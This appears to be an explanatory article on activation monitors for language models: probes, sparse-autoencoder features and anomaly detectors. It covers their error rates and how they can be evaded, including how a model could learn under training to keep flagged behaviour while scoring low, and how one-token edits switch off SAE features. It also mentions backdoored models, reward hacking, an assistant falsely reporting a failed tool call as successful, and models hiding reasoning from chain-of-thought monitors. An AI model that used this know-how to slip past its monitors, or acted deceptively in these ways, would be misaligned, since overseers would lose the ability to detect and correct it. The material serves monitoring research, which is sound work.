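# Evasion of sparse-autoencoder monitors and activation anomaly detectors

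## What activation monitors do and what it means to evade one

An activation monitor reads a language model's internal state while the model runs and flags states that suggest harmful or abnormal behaviour, unlike a content filter, which reads only the input and output text. Developers use activation monitors to catch users who want help with an attack and models that act outside their instructions. A user or model evades the monitor when such behaviour occurs without being flagged.

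A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries each token through a stack of layers as a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Activations hold much information about what the model is computing, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the raw numbers are opaque to a human reader. A monitor reduces them to a single number that somebody can act on.

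The main alternative to activation monitoring is to read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers, but this has become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and stresses the need for auditing techniques that go beyond it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute, finds that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. OpenAI already uses activation monitors. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that run at every token a model produces and refer possible problems to more expensive automated investigators.

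### From activation to flag

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the steps for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the monitors that Google DeepMind now runs in Gemini. A prompt passes through the model as usual, and the monitor takes the activation x_j of every token j at one layer near the middle. In the simplest design, the linear probe, developers have learned a vector w of the same length as the activation. The monitor multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives w·x_j, and then averages over all n tokens of the prompt:

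s = (1/n) Σ w·x_j

The monitor adds a constant to s and uses a standard function to map the sum to a number between 0 and 1. If that number exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises a flag. Whether to then refuse, look more closely, or call in a person is a separate decision. Monitoring takes little extra compute because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues' best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to judge the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

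The averaging step can hide a short harmful request in a long document. If the request takes up 50 tokens of a 50,000-token document, it contributes only a thousandth of the mean. Kramár and colleagues found that existing designs trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and that training on long prompts instead raised the cost more than tenfold. One of their remedies replaces the average with a maximum, so that the highest-scoring tokens decide the result however much text surrounds them.

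### Monitors with and without examples of harm

For a supervised probe, developers collect examples that do and do not show some behaviour, label them, and fit the vector w so that the two groups receive different scores.

A probe can work with very little labelled data. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* studies a model with a backdoor, a change that alters a model's behaviour only when a particular trigger is present. The model wrote insecure code for coding questions set in 2024 and normal code for those set in 2023. The researchers built a probe from a single contrast between activations where the assistant answers yes to a question about doing something dangerous and activations where it answers no. This probe separated the two sets of coding questions almost perfectly. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) finds that a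 probe does better when the model reads a prompt about the task, especially when training examples are scarce or the test data differ from them.

An unsupervised monitor is meant to detect dangers that nobody thought of beforehand. Its developers fit it to activations without labels for harm, often using only normal data, and then look for departures from the patterns in those activations. Some monitors use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned features, and watch those features. Others measure how far an activation lies from the normal ones, for instance by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much normal data vary in each direction.

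Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, describe a guard model, a safety classifier trained on labelled conversations, as answering "is this safe?" and an anomaly detector as answering "is this something I've seen before?" In one of their examples, every call to an outside tool in the training data succeeds and is labelled safe. In deployment, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model has learned that tool calls are safe and lets the conversation through, while the detector flags it because the error message is new. The detector would flag an honest report of the same error for the same reason. To measure false alarms of this kind, Feng and colleagues include harmless conversations translated into Swahili in their benchmark. They suggest that developers add such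 cases to the training data as they find them.

One reason to use unsupervised monitors is to catch failures that nobody foresaw. Against an adversary, the case for them is a little different and partly geometric. A linear probe on a single activation measures one direction, so an adversary only has to control the activation in that direction, whatever it contains in the thousands of others. An anomaly detector has no fixed definition of harm, and so perhaps no single boundary to cross. To evade it, the adversary has to make the activation look ordinary in every direction the detector measures while the model still does the harmful thing, which is impossible if harmful computation always leaves an unusual trace.

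An unsupervised monitor also compares a score with a threshold, so it too has a boundary, which surrounds the normal data. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) take the view that all methods of this family share a vulnerability, since an adversary can produce harmful behaviour whose activations mimic normal ones. Whether this is true, and how much effort it would take the adversary, is largely an empirical question.

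### Counting the errors

A monitor can miss harmful cases or flag harmless ones, and developers trade one error against the other when they set the threshold. Recall is the share of harmful cases the monitor flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has 90% recall at 1% FPR. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful conversations and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so a reviewer would open about 112 flagged conversations for every harmful one found. If the monitor blocked whatever it flagged, nearly all the people it blocked would have done nothing wrong. For half of the flags to be right at the same recall, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm in 11,000 harmless conversations.

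So the threshold has to be strict, which lowers recall. The AUROC, the figure researchers report most often, does not show how much recall is lost. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a monitor has an AUROC of 0.95 and the scores of harmless and harmful conversations follow two bell curves of equal width, its recall is 50% at 1% FPR and 8% at 0.01% FPR. In the example above, a monitor set to 0.01% FPR would find 8 harmful conversations, miss 92 and raise 100 false alarms.

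A high AUROC may also measure the wrong thing. If the harmful examples in a dataset differ from the harmless ones in topic or format, a probe can separate them by that difference alone. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of activation monitors for language-model agents, cites earlier work in which a detector that scored 0.998 had not necessarily identified malicious content, and a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 could reduce success once its output triggered interventions.

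Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily. Keeping both rates low is hard in their domain because requests for help with an attack closely resemble those that security staff make for defence. Adding a second classifier can help. In their cascade, the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the uncertain ones, which are fewer than 10% of the total. The cascade missed less harm than the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. A second classifier also makes a higher false-alarm rate acceptable in the probe. If it wrongly confirmed 1% of the 9,999 false alarms in the example, about 100 would remain alongside at most 90 correct flags, few enough for a human team to handle.

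According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026), OpenAI tunes its probes to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms because a reviewing model follows. It skips the probes for its frontier training runs and the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, and sends everything to the reviewing model.

The threshold also affects how easily an adversary can evade the monitor. At 0.01% FPR, a harmful conversation can look atypical and still pass, as long as it scores no higher than the highest-scoring one in 10,000 harmless conversations, and a million conversations will include some harmless ones that are very odd. This applies to both anomaly detectors and probes.

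### Who the adversary is

What an adversary can do to a monitor depends on which part of the system the adversary controls.

An attacker who writes the input, such as a user or someone who wrote a web page the model reads, controls only text. The attacker can't change the model's weights, so they can reach only activations that some text produces, and that text must still get the harmful work done. Anthropic and Google DeepMind designed their published probe systems with malicious users in mind. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) compares the two systems and notes that both address misuse, but neither addresses the possibility that a model could learn to evade its probe during training.

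An attacker who supplies or alters the model has far more freedom than one who only writes prompts. In the setting Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe, the defender receives trained weights, knows nothing about the training data or process, and has a small trusted set of examples on which the model is known to behave normally. A backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears, so tests on ordinary inputs will not expose it. Because the supplier shapes the weights, the supplier can also influence the activations when the trigger appears, which a prompt writer cannot do. Researchers study backdoors partly as a stand-in for models that reason deceptively of their own accord, which they have no reliable way to obtain.

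The third adversary is the model itself, which can learn to evade a monitor without anyone intending harm. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. If developers lower the reward whenever a monitor raises a flag, the model can avoid the penalty equally well by giving up the flagged behaviour or by keeping it in a form whose activations score low. Developers who instead discard the training runs that raise flags apply a weaker pressure in the same direction.

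Developers are aware that training against a monitor can encourage evasion. Anthropic runs a separate monitor that searches training data for reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task), and Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that the company says it does not train its models against that monitor. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has a section on monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to obfuscate or evade. *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces a passage of the Astra system card in which OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives to chain-of-thought monitoring that it is investigating. If activation monitoring replaces chain-of-thought monitoring, developers will probably be more tempted to train against it.

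### Unfamiliar data and adaptive adversaries

A monitor often misses harm that nobody has tried to hide. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long documents because the documents were unlike the training data, and so was the failed tool call in Feng and colleagues' example. Ordinary engineering, such as a better design or more varied training data, can reduce these failures. Researchers can measure the improvement with a static test, in which they run the monitor on a fixed set of examples and count its errors.

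An adaptive adversary knows the monitor and bases each attempt on how the monitor responded to the last one. A fixed set of examples cannot do this, so an adaptive test needs a person or search program that repeatedly tries to evade the monitor being tested.

The two are easy to confuse when the fixed set consists of attacks. Known jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training) are adversarial, but if their writers were targeting other defences, a monitor that catches them has passed only a static test. The same caution applies to the sleeper-agent probe, because the backdoored model was trained before the probe was built, and nothing in that training rewarded a low score on it.

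Kramár and colleagues improved their monitors' performance on unfamiliar data. Their new designs handled long prompts, and combining design with varied training data helped more broadly. However, they say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they cite recent arguments that such a reduction is extremely challenging, if not impossible.

OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that its probes did not flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), it does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. Lowering the probe's score does not help an adversary avoid this random sample. If a model misbehaves on 20 separate occasions and evades the probe every time, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of them reaches the reviewer, which must still recognise the misbehaviour.

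## How sparse-autoencoder features are used as a monitor

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to interpret models. An SAE is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. A language model represents more concepts than its activations have entries, so it represents each concept as a direction that overlaps slightly with many others, and any single entry mixes several concepts. An SAE tries to recover the separate directions from a large collection of activations. It learns them without labels, so it might learn a feature for a danger that nobody has thought to label. But a monitor also needs a rule for which features raise a flag, and most such rules need labelled examples of harm.

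### How an SAE encodes an activation

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a vector z of feature strengths, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the activation. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, write the two steps as

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz

The matrix W has one row per feature, b is a list of offsets, and each column of D is the direction that one feature contributes to the approximation. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength. An SAE has many more features than the activation has entries. The one that Suresh and colleagues use for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B turns 4,096 entries into 65,536 feature strengths.

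Training adjusts W, b and D to make the following loss small over many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its approximation. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The developer chooses λ to balance the two. The penalty keeps nearly all features off on any one input. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) reports about 100 active features out of 16,384 for some of its models.

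Suppose an activation has two entries, x = (3, 4), and the SAE has three features. For simplicity, let the rows of W equal the feature directions, and let the offsets be −4, −5 and −0.5.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder's calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 4 − 5 = −1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 4.5 |

Only feature 3 is active. The decoder multiplies that feature's direction by 4.5 and gets x̂ = (2.7, 3.6), which differs from the activation by (0.3, 0.4). The squared reconstruction error is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45, and the loss is 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70.

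SAEs differ mainly in how the encoder decides which features stay on:

- A ReLU encoder keeps every positive value.
- A TopK encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the developer fixes the number of active features directly.
- A JumpReLU encoder sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger values as they are.

### Reading one named feature

The simplest SAE monitor tracks one feature with a relevant description and raises a flag when the feature's activation exceeds a threshold. A language model usually writes the descriptions, based on the passages that activate each feature most strongly. A developer who trusts these descriptions needs no labelled examples of harm, except any used to set the threshold.

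Automatic descriptions of features are not reliable enough for developers to find the right feature by searching them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989. Its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a developer who searched the descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

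Researchers tend to choose features by their behaviour on labelled prompts. According to *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026), a safety feature should be active on harmful requests that the model refuses and suppressed on jailbreaks that succeed, with benign prompts as the baseline. Finding one therefore requires examples of all three. A developer who picks a feature because it activates on known attacks is using supervision, even if the SAE was trained without labels. The developer uses the labels to select an existing direction rather than to fit a new one, as with a probe, but in both cases the monitor is tuned to the attacks in the sample.

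A single feature also detects less than a probe does. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results on detecting harmful intent in user prompts. Their best single feature did much worse than a linear probe and could not even fit the training examples. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 that show whether a question can be answered from the accompanying passage. On the dataset they searched, the best features reached an accuracy of about 0.8, and a linear probe reached about 0.9.

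Jailbreaks can also weaken the features a monitor relies on, even when nobody designed them to evade an SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compares harmful requests with and without such jailbreaks. All of the 25 features it ranks highest for Llama 3.1 8B are weaker when the jailbreak is present, and only six fire on any of the jailbroken training samples. A monitor that relied only on the other 19 would miss the harmful request in every one of those samples.

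### Training a sparse probe on many features

A developer can also use labelled data to choose the features. Kantamneni and colleagues run labelled examples through the encoder and rank the features by how much their average strength differs between the two classes. They keep the top 16 or 128, out of as many as a million, and fit a logistic regression to those alone. A linear probe on raw activations is usually fitted the same way and needs the same labels, so the two probes differ only in their inputs.

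A probe on the features has less information than a probe on the raw activations. In the example above, the activations (3.8, 3.4) and (3, 4) give exactly the same feature strengths: 0, 0 and 4.5. No probe on the features can therefore separate them, although a linear probe on the raw activations can.

Smith and colleagues measured this loss by fitting a linear probe to the SAE's reconstructions instead of the activations. Performance fell by 0.002 on prompts like those in training and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE lost little of what the probe needed for the first group and more of what it needed for the second. If these figures are AUROC, the measure they report for the ordinary probe, the second is a drop from 0.999 to about 0.951. If the probe's scores were normally distributed with equal variance in both classes, that drop would cut recall at 1% FPR from 98% to about 50%.

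An SAE may also lack features for anything missing from its training data. Smith and colleagues started with SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with no real conversations. They suspected that chat-specific features were missing, so they continued training the SAEs on chat data. This closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

One might still expect sparse probes to do better, because a linear probe has thousands of weights and can easily pick up accidental differences between the classes. If SAE features correspond to real concepts, a probe that can use only a few of them is less able to do this. It might then do slightly worse on familiar data but better on unfamiliar data, which matters more for a monitor. Kantamneni and colleagues and the DeepMind team both started with roughly this expectation.

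Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another, to test whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods improves performance. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score, first from the five ordinary methods and then with SAE probes included, and compared the results on test data. When data were plentiful and balanced, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

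They then made the tasks harder in ways that ought to favour sparsity. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, shrank one class to 5% of the data, or flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results in any of these settings. They also changed the test data on eight tasks, for instance by translating it, and logistic regression on raw activations generally performed better than the SAE probe.

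One of the eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". One feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones. The feature responds to the English words and does not fire on the French translation, so the SAE had learned something narrower than the feature's description suggested. A monitor for dangerous requests would have the same weakness if its features were tied to the wording of the requests.

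SAE probes can also look better than they are if the baseline is weak. Earlier work at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probes combine information from the whole prompt too.

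The DeepMind experiment is closer to what a safety monitor has to do. Smith and colleagues trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts, with four kinds of jailbreak added to the harmful ones. The unfamiliar test set came from other collections and used two jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It also included harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a harmful question. They labeled harmful prompts as harmful even if the jailbreak worked.

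The linear probe's AUROC on this set was about 0.999. Sparse probes with around 20 features performed almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs because an SAE also helped the linear probe. While preparing the data, the DeepMind team noticed that one of the most useful SAE features responded to question marks, which appeared only in the harmless examples. The team removed this and other clues from the data. Without the SAE, the linear probe might have learned to look for question marks and then failed on the new prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws without an SAE by looking at the text on which an ordinary probe scores highest. The DeepMind team later gave SAE research a lower priority, citing its own result and other groups' negative findings.

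Heindrich and colleagues got more mixed results when they tested their answerability features on other kinds of question. A few features matched the linear probe on one dataset, and a few did well on questions about celebrities, where the linear probe did badly. The features failed on a set of yes-or-no questions. Combining several features raised accuracy on the original dataset but did not beat the best single feature on the others. The SAE did contain features that worked on the other datasets, but the search on the original data had not ranked them near the top. The researchers needed labels from the new data to find them, and such labels are not available when monitoring for unforeseen harm.

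Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the DeepMind post, argues that such experiments are weak evidence about the quality of SAEs. He thinks even a perfect dictionary might not give sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. He would expect more from experiments in which someone reads the feature descriptions and removes the irrelevant features. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small version of this, with a language model as the reader. On two of three tasks, keeping only the most relevant of eight features raised the AUROC on the changed data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than it had fallen when the data changed. The linear probe does better whether the dictionary or the idea of sparsity is to blame, so the distinction matters little to someone choosing a monitor.

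Sparsity helped in one of Kantamneni and colleagues' cases. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, about a quarter of the labels are wrong according to the majority vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, a classifier built on a single feature agreed with the corrected labels considerably more often than logistic regression did. The feature was learned without the labels, so their errors had less influence on it. The two classifiers were about equally accurate over the whole dataset.

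### Counting features that fire on attacks

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) reports a better result for SAEs, on images. It presents SAEgis, a detector of adversarial images for vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. An adversarial image contains small changes that make the model describe something other than what the picture shows. SAEgis compares feature strengths on clean and adversarial images and selects the 256 features that respond most to the attacks. For a new image, it counts how many of these are active, averaged over the image tokens, and flags the image if the count exceeds a threshold.

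The developers used only clean images to set the threshold, choosing it so that 2% of a clean sample would exceed it. But selecting the features requires adversarial examples, so the method is lightly supervised. In one test, ten adversarial images were enough for reasonable performance.

When training and test images came from the same dataset, a version of SAEgis that averages three layers reached 97.0% recall, slightly below the 98.6% of a comparison method that uses the model's raw hidden states. SAEgis did better when the features came from one dataset, such as photographs, and the test images from another, such as medical scans. Its recall was lower, at 96.2% against 99.9%, but it flagged far fewer clean images. The published precision figures imply that, of the 100 clean images in each test, SAEgis flagged about 8 on average and the comparison method about 47.

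Sparsity was meant to bring this kind of generalisation, and the gap is large, but the result is less conclusive than it looks. The comparison method measures how similar an image is to the average clean image and the average adversarial one. Trained linear probes beat SAEs on text, but the paper does not test one on the same hidden states. The comparison method also caught almost every adversarial image, so its clean scores may just have shifted on the new dataset. If so, resetting the threshold with a few clean images from that dataset might have recovered much of the lost performance.

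SAEgis also exceeded its target false-positive rate, flagging 22 of 100 clean images in the worst case instead of the intended 2. When its features came from an older attack and it was tested on newer ones, the single-layer version lost almost half its recall, while the three-layer version lost only one percentage point. None of these attacks was designed to evade SAEgis, so the results don't measure how well it detects attacks that are.

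### Treating poor reconstruction as a warning

A monitor can also flag inputs that the SAE reconstructs poorly, regardless of what the features mean. In the earlier example, the activation (3, −4) is as long as (3, 4) but lies in a direction that the three features do not cover. All three stay off, so the reconstruction is (0, 0) and the error is 25, compared with 0.25 before. This kind of monitor needs only normal data to set its threshold, not examples of harm.

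Suresh and colleagues combine the error with a second sign of trouble, the activity of features that are usually off. Their energy score is

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here, s is the median reconstruction error on the training data and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i fires. The logarithm gives rare features more weight, so a feature that fires on one example in 1,000 has a weight of about 6.9, compared with 2.2 for one that fires on one in ten. Suresh and colleagues use only SAEs with a penalty on feature strength, because a TopK encoder activates the same number of features no matter how strange the input is.

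To test the score on data that were certainly unfamiliar, they trained a small model on simple stories without typos and then misspelled some of the words. When 20% of the words had typos, the score separated altered text from clean text with an AUROC of 0.815, somewhat better than Mahalanobis distance. At 80%, the AUROC was 0.999, and a threshold two standard deviations above the mean caught 99.8% of the altered samples while flagging 2.3% of the clean ones. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations reduced false alarms to 0.2% and recall to 88.6%.

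Successful jailbreaks were much harder to separate from failed ones. Suresh and colleagues ran 9,938 jailbreak prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, and 46% succeeded. The successful prompts activated more features on average, but a detector that used only the number of extra features caught 67.4% of the successes and wrongly flagged 32% of the failures. The study compares jailbreaks only with each other, so it does not show how often such a detector would flag ordinary users.

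The finding that jailbreaks suppress features comes from comparing a harmful request with the same request inside a jailbreak, while the finding of more active features comes from comparing successful jailbreaks with failed ones. Both could be true if a successful jailbreak suppresses the features that belong to the harmful request and activates many unrelated ones.

SAEgis tested reconstruction error as a score and found almost no difference between clean and adversarial images, even though particular features separated the two very well. An SAE can reconstruct an input accurately using features that are themselves signs of an attack. The same should hold for much harmful text. High reconstruction error indicates that an input is unfamiliar, but harmful requests are often similar to the general text used to train an SAE, which includes plenty of crime and violence and gives the SAE features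 for them.

Chen and colleagues fit the SAE to safe inputs only. They group these inputs into clusters with similar active features and adapt the SAE slightly to each cluster. The monitor assigns a new input to the nearest cluster and uses the reconstruction error from that cluster's version of the SAE. Its AUROC ranged from 0.794 to 0.919 across six models, while a supervised linear probe scored between 0.972 and 0.993.

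The best of these results, on OpenAI's open model GPT-oss 20B, was 0.919, compared with 0.990 for the probe. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, recall at 1% FPR would be about 36% for the SAE monitor and 83% for the probe. Unlike the SAE monitor, the probe was trained on examples of the target harm. Chen and colleagues report near-optimal performance when their methods can use labels for about 1% of the data to adjust each cluster's scores.

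## How stable sparse-autoencoder features are when the input changes

An SAE feature gets its label from texts that activate it, so those texts do not show which relevant inputs it misses. A feature labelled "requests for help with theft" may be active on twenty such requests and inactive on the next, which a monitor relying on that feature would miss. For monitoring, the label has to remain accurate when the wording changes but the meaning does not.

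### Ordinary rewording

Some features fail to activate on text similar to passages that do activate them, even when nobody is trying to switch them off. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 short passages that activate a given feature and had a language model write ten similar ones. They call the share of new passages that activate the feature its sensitivity.

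They first studied an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well, but of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges compared passages that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's own examples and rated 79% of them indistinguishable, against 83% for genuine examples, so the choice of new passages did not explain the failures.

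Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens of text, so these averages might not include a feature for an uncommon kind of harm.

A feature's label can also imply more than the feature detects. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied features that activate much more strongly on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They took the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45% and 90% of these features activated measurably more strongly on unrelated text when a few words or phrases typical of the reasoning texts were added to it.

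For each of 248 of the remaining features, a language model wrote texts unrelated to reasoning that were meant to activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning texts to try to stop them from activating it. Ma and colleagues concluded that none of the 248 tracked reasoning itself. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down". The study is about reasoning, not harm, but researchers choose safety features in much the same way, by comparing how strongly features activate on two sets of prompts.

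### Changes chosen to mislead

An adversary can search for the rewording that changes the features most. *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such a search can change them with very small edits. A revised version appeared at a 2026 conference as *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*.

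An SAE is robust, in their sense, if texts with similar meanings have similar features and texts with different meanings have different ones. Since nobody can measure meaning directly, Li and colleagues count the tokens inserted, deleted or replaced. For a text x with feature strengths z, they look for the altered text x′, with strengths z′, that solves

max d_z(z, z′) subject to d_x(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here d_x is the number of edits, ε is the number allowed, and d_z is the distance between the two sets of features. The larger the maximum, the less robust the SAE. To compare whole sets, they list the k strongest features of each text and take

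d_z = 1 − (number of features on both lists) / k

If k is 100 and the two lists share 20 features, the distance is 0.8. For a single feature, the distance is 1 if the feature switches on or off and 0 otherwise. Counting edits is a crude way to measure change in meaning, because inserting "not" is one edit and can reverse a sentence, so the researchers also check whether the model still understands the text in the same way.

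The tests cover four scenarios, which combine two goals with two scopes. In an untargeted attack, the adversary tries to move the features away from those of the original text in any direction. In a targeted attack, the adversary tries to move them toward those of an unrelated text. Either attack can aim to change the whole set of features or one chosen feature. The main experiments use Meta's Llama 3 8B with a TopK SAE at layer 20 and Gemma 2 9B with a JumpReLU SAE at layer 30. Both SAEs have about 131,000 features. The texts are 100 pairs of sentences, and each pair has one sentence about art or the humanities and one about science or technology. Each sentence is 20 to 25 tokens long.

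The adversary changes or appends a single token in every test except the targeted test on the whole set, where it appends three. The ranges in the table cover both kinds of edit.

| Scenario | What was measured | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, whole set | Strongest features replaced | 85–89% | 80–86% |
| Targeted, whole set | Rise in overlap with the unrelated text | 29–75% | 32–69% |
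| Untargeted, one feature | Strongest features switched off | 23–34% | 31–33% |
| Targeted, one feature | Features of the original switched off | 86–91% | 82–85% |
| Targeted, one feature | Features of the unrelated text switched on | 56–59% | 61–63% |

The rise in overlap must be relative, because the paired sentences started with about 31% of their strongest features in common, and adding 70 percentage points would exceed 100%. On this reading, the three-token strings raised the overlap to about 54%.

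The fourth row matters more than the third for a monitor. The third row covers the features that are strongest on the original text, and some of these are active on almost any text. The features in the fourth row are active on the original text and off, or nearly off, on the unrelated text. A developer would choose this kind of feature to detect a topic, and one token was usually enough to switch it off. Results on 300 pairs of news headlines were similar. The search failed completely in one case, when it tried to switch on the features that were weakest on the original text. Li and colleagues think many of these are dead features, which no input can activate.

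Replacing one token in a request for shoplifting instructions moved a feature from the fifth strongest to the 53,728th. The search also switched off two features with clear labels in Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features, on the sentences that had activated them most.

The edits changed the model's interpretation of the sentences much less. Li and colleagues prompted the model to describe what each sentence was about before and after the edit, and another language model judged whether the two descriptions differed notably. In 93% to 100% of the successful cases, the judge found no notable difference. This check is coarse, since a sentence about architecture with three stray technical words at the end is still about architecture. The 2026 version also reports that the edits did not notably affect the base model's activations. It softens the 2025 version's conclusion that SAE features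 may be ill-suited to monitoring by adding "without further denoising or postprocessing".

The results of Li and colleagues may overstate the threat to a monitor, because their main experiments read the features at only one position, the last token of a short phrase that follows the sentence and prompts the model to name its topic. In these models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so appending a string to a request cannot change any feature on the request's own tokens. A monitor that takes each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt would still detect those features. Replacing a token is a greater threat to such a monitor, because it can change the features on every later token. The two Neuronpedia features failed under token replacement, each on the words that normally activate it.

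### Why the encoder can make features unstable

Li and colleagues compare models and layers, and they check the model's understanding to try to separate the SAE's weakness from the model's own. They do not test the effect of changing only the encoder, so the explanations below are inferences from how encoders work, except where another study has tested them.

An SAE feature starts as a linear score, like a probe, so a relatively small change in the activation can change either score a lot. For example, if the feature's encoder row has length 1 and an activation of length 100 moves by 10 along that row, the score changes by 10, even though the activation has moved by only a tenth of its length. But developers fit a probe's direction to separate harmful from harmless examples, whereas SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and the use of few features, and neither of those two goals requires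 a feature to stay on when the wording changes.

The encoder then applies a cut-off. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 2 and its score falls from 2.1 to 1.9. Its strength falls from 2.1 to 0, while the output of a linear probe with the same direction would fall by only 0.2. A monitor that adds up several features loses the whole contribution of each one that falls below its threshold. The threshold alone cannot explain the feature that dropped to 53,728th place. The encoder keeps only a small fraction of its features active, so a feature ranked that low is far below the cut-off, and its underlying score must have fallen a long way.

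With a TopK encoder, a feature can also switch off without any change in its own score. Suppose the encoder keeps the two highest-scoring features and the scores are 5, 4, 3 and 1. If an added word raises the third score from 3 to 4.5, the encoder keeps the features scoring 5 and 4.5 and sets the feature that scored 4 to zero, although the text contains as much of that feature's concept as before. An adversary could therefore hide a concept by adding others.

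Competition among features for a fixed number of places is probably not the main reason one token can switch off topic features. The Gemma SAE has a separate threshold for each feature and does not fix the number of active features, yet one token switched off its topic features almost as often as in the TopK SAE for Llama. The comparison is rough because the models and layers also differ. The whole-set measure provides little evidence on this point, because it counts only the k strongest features and so imposes competition on both SAEs.

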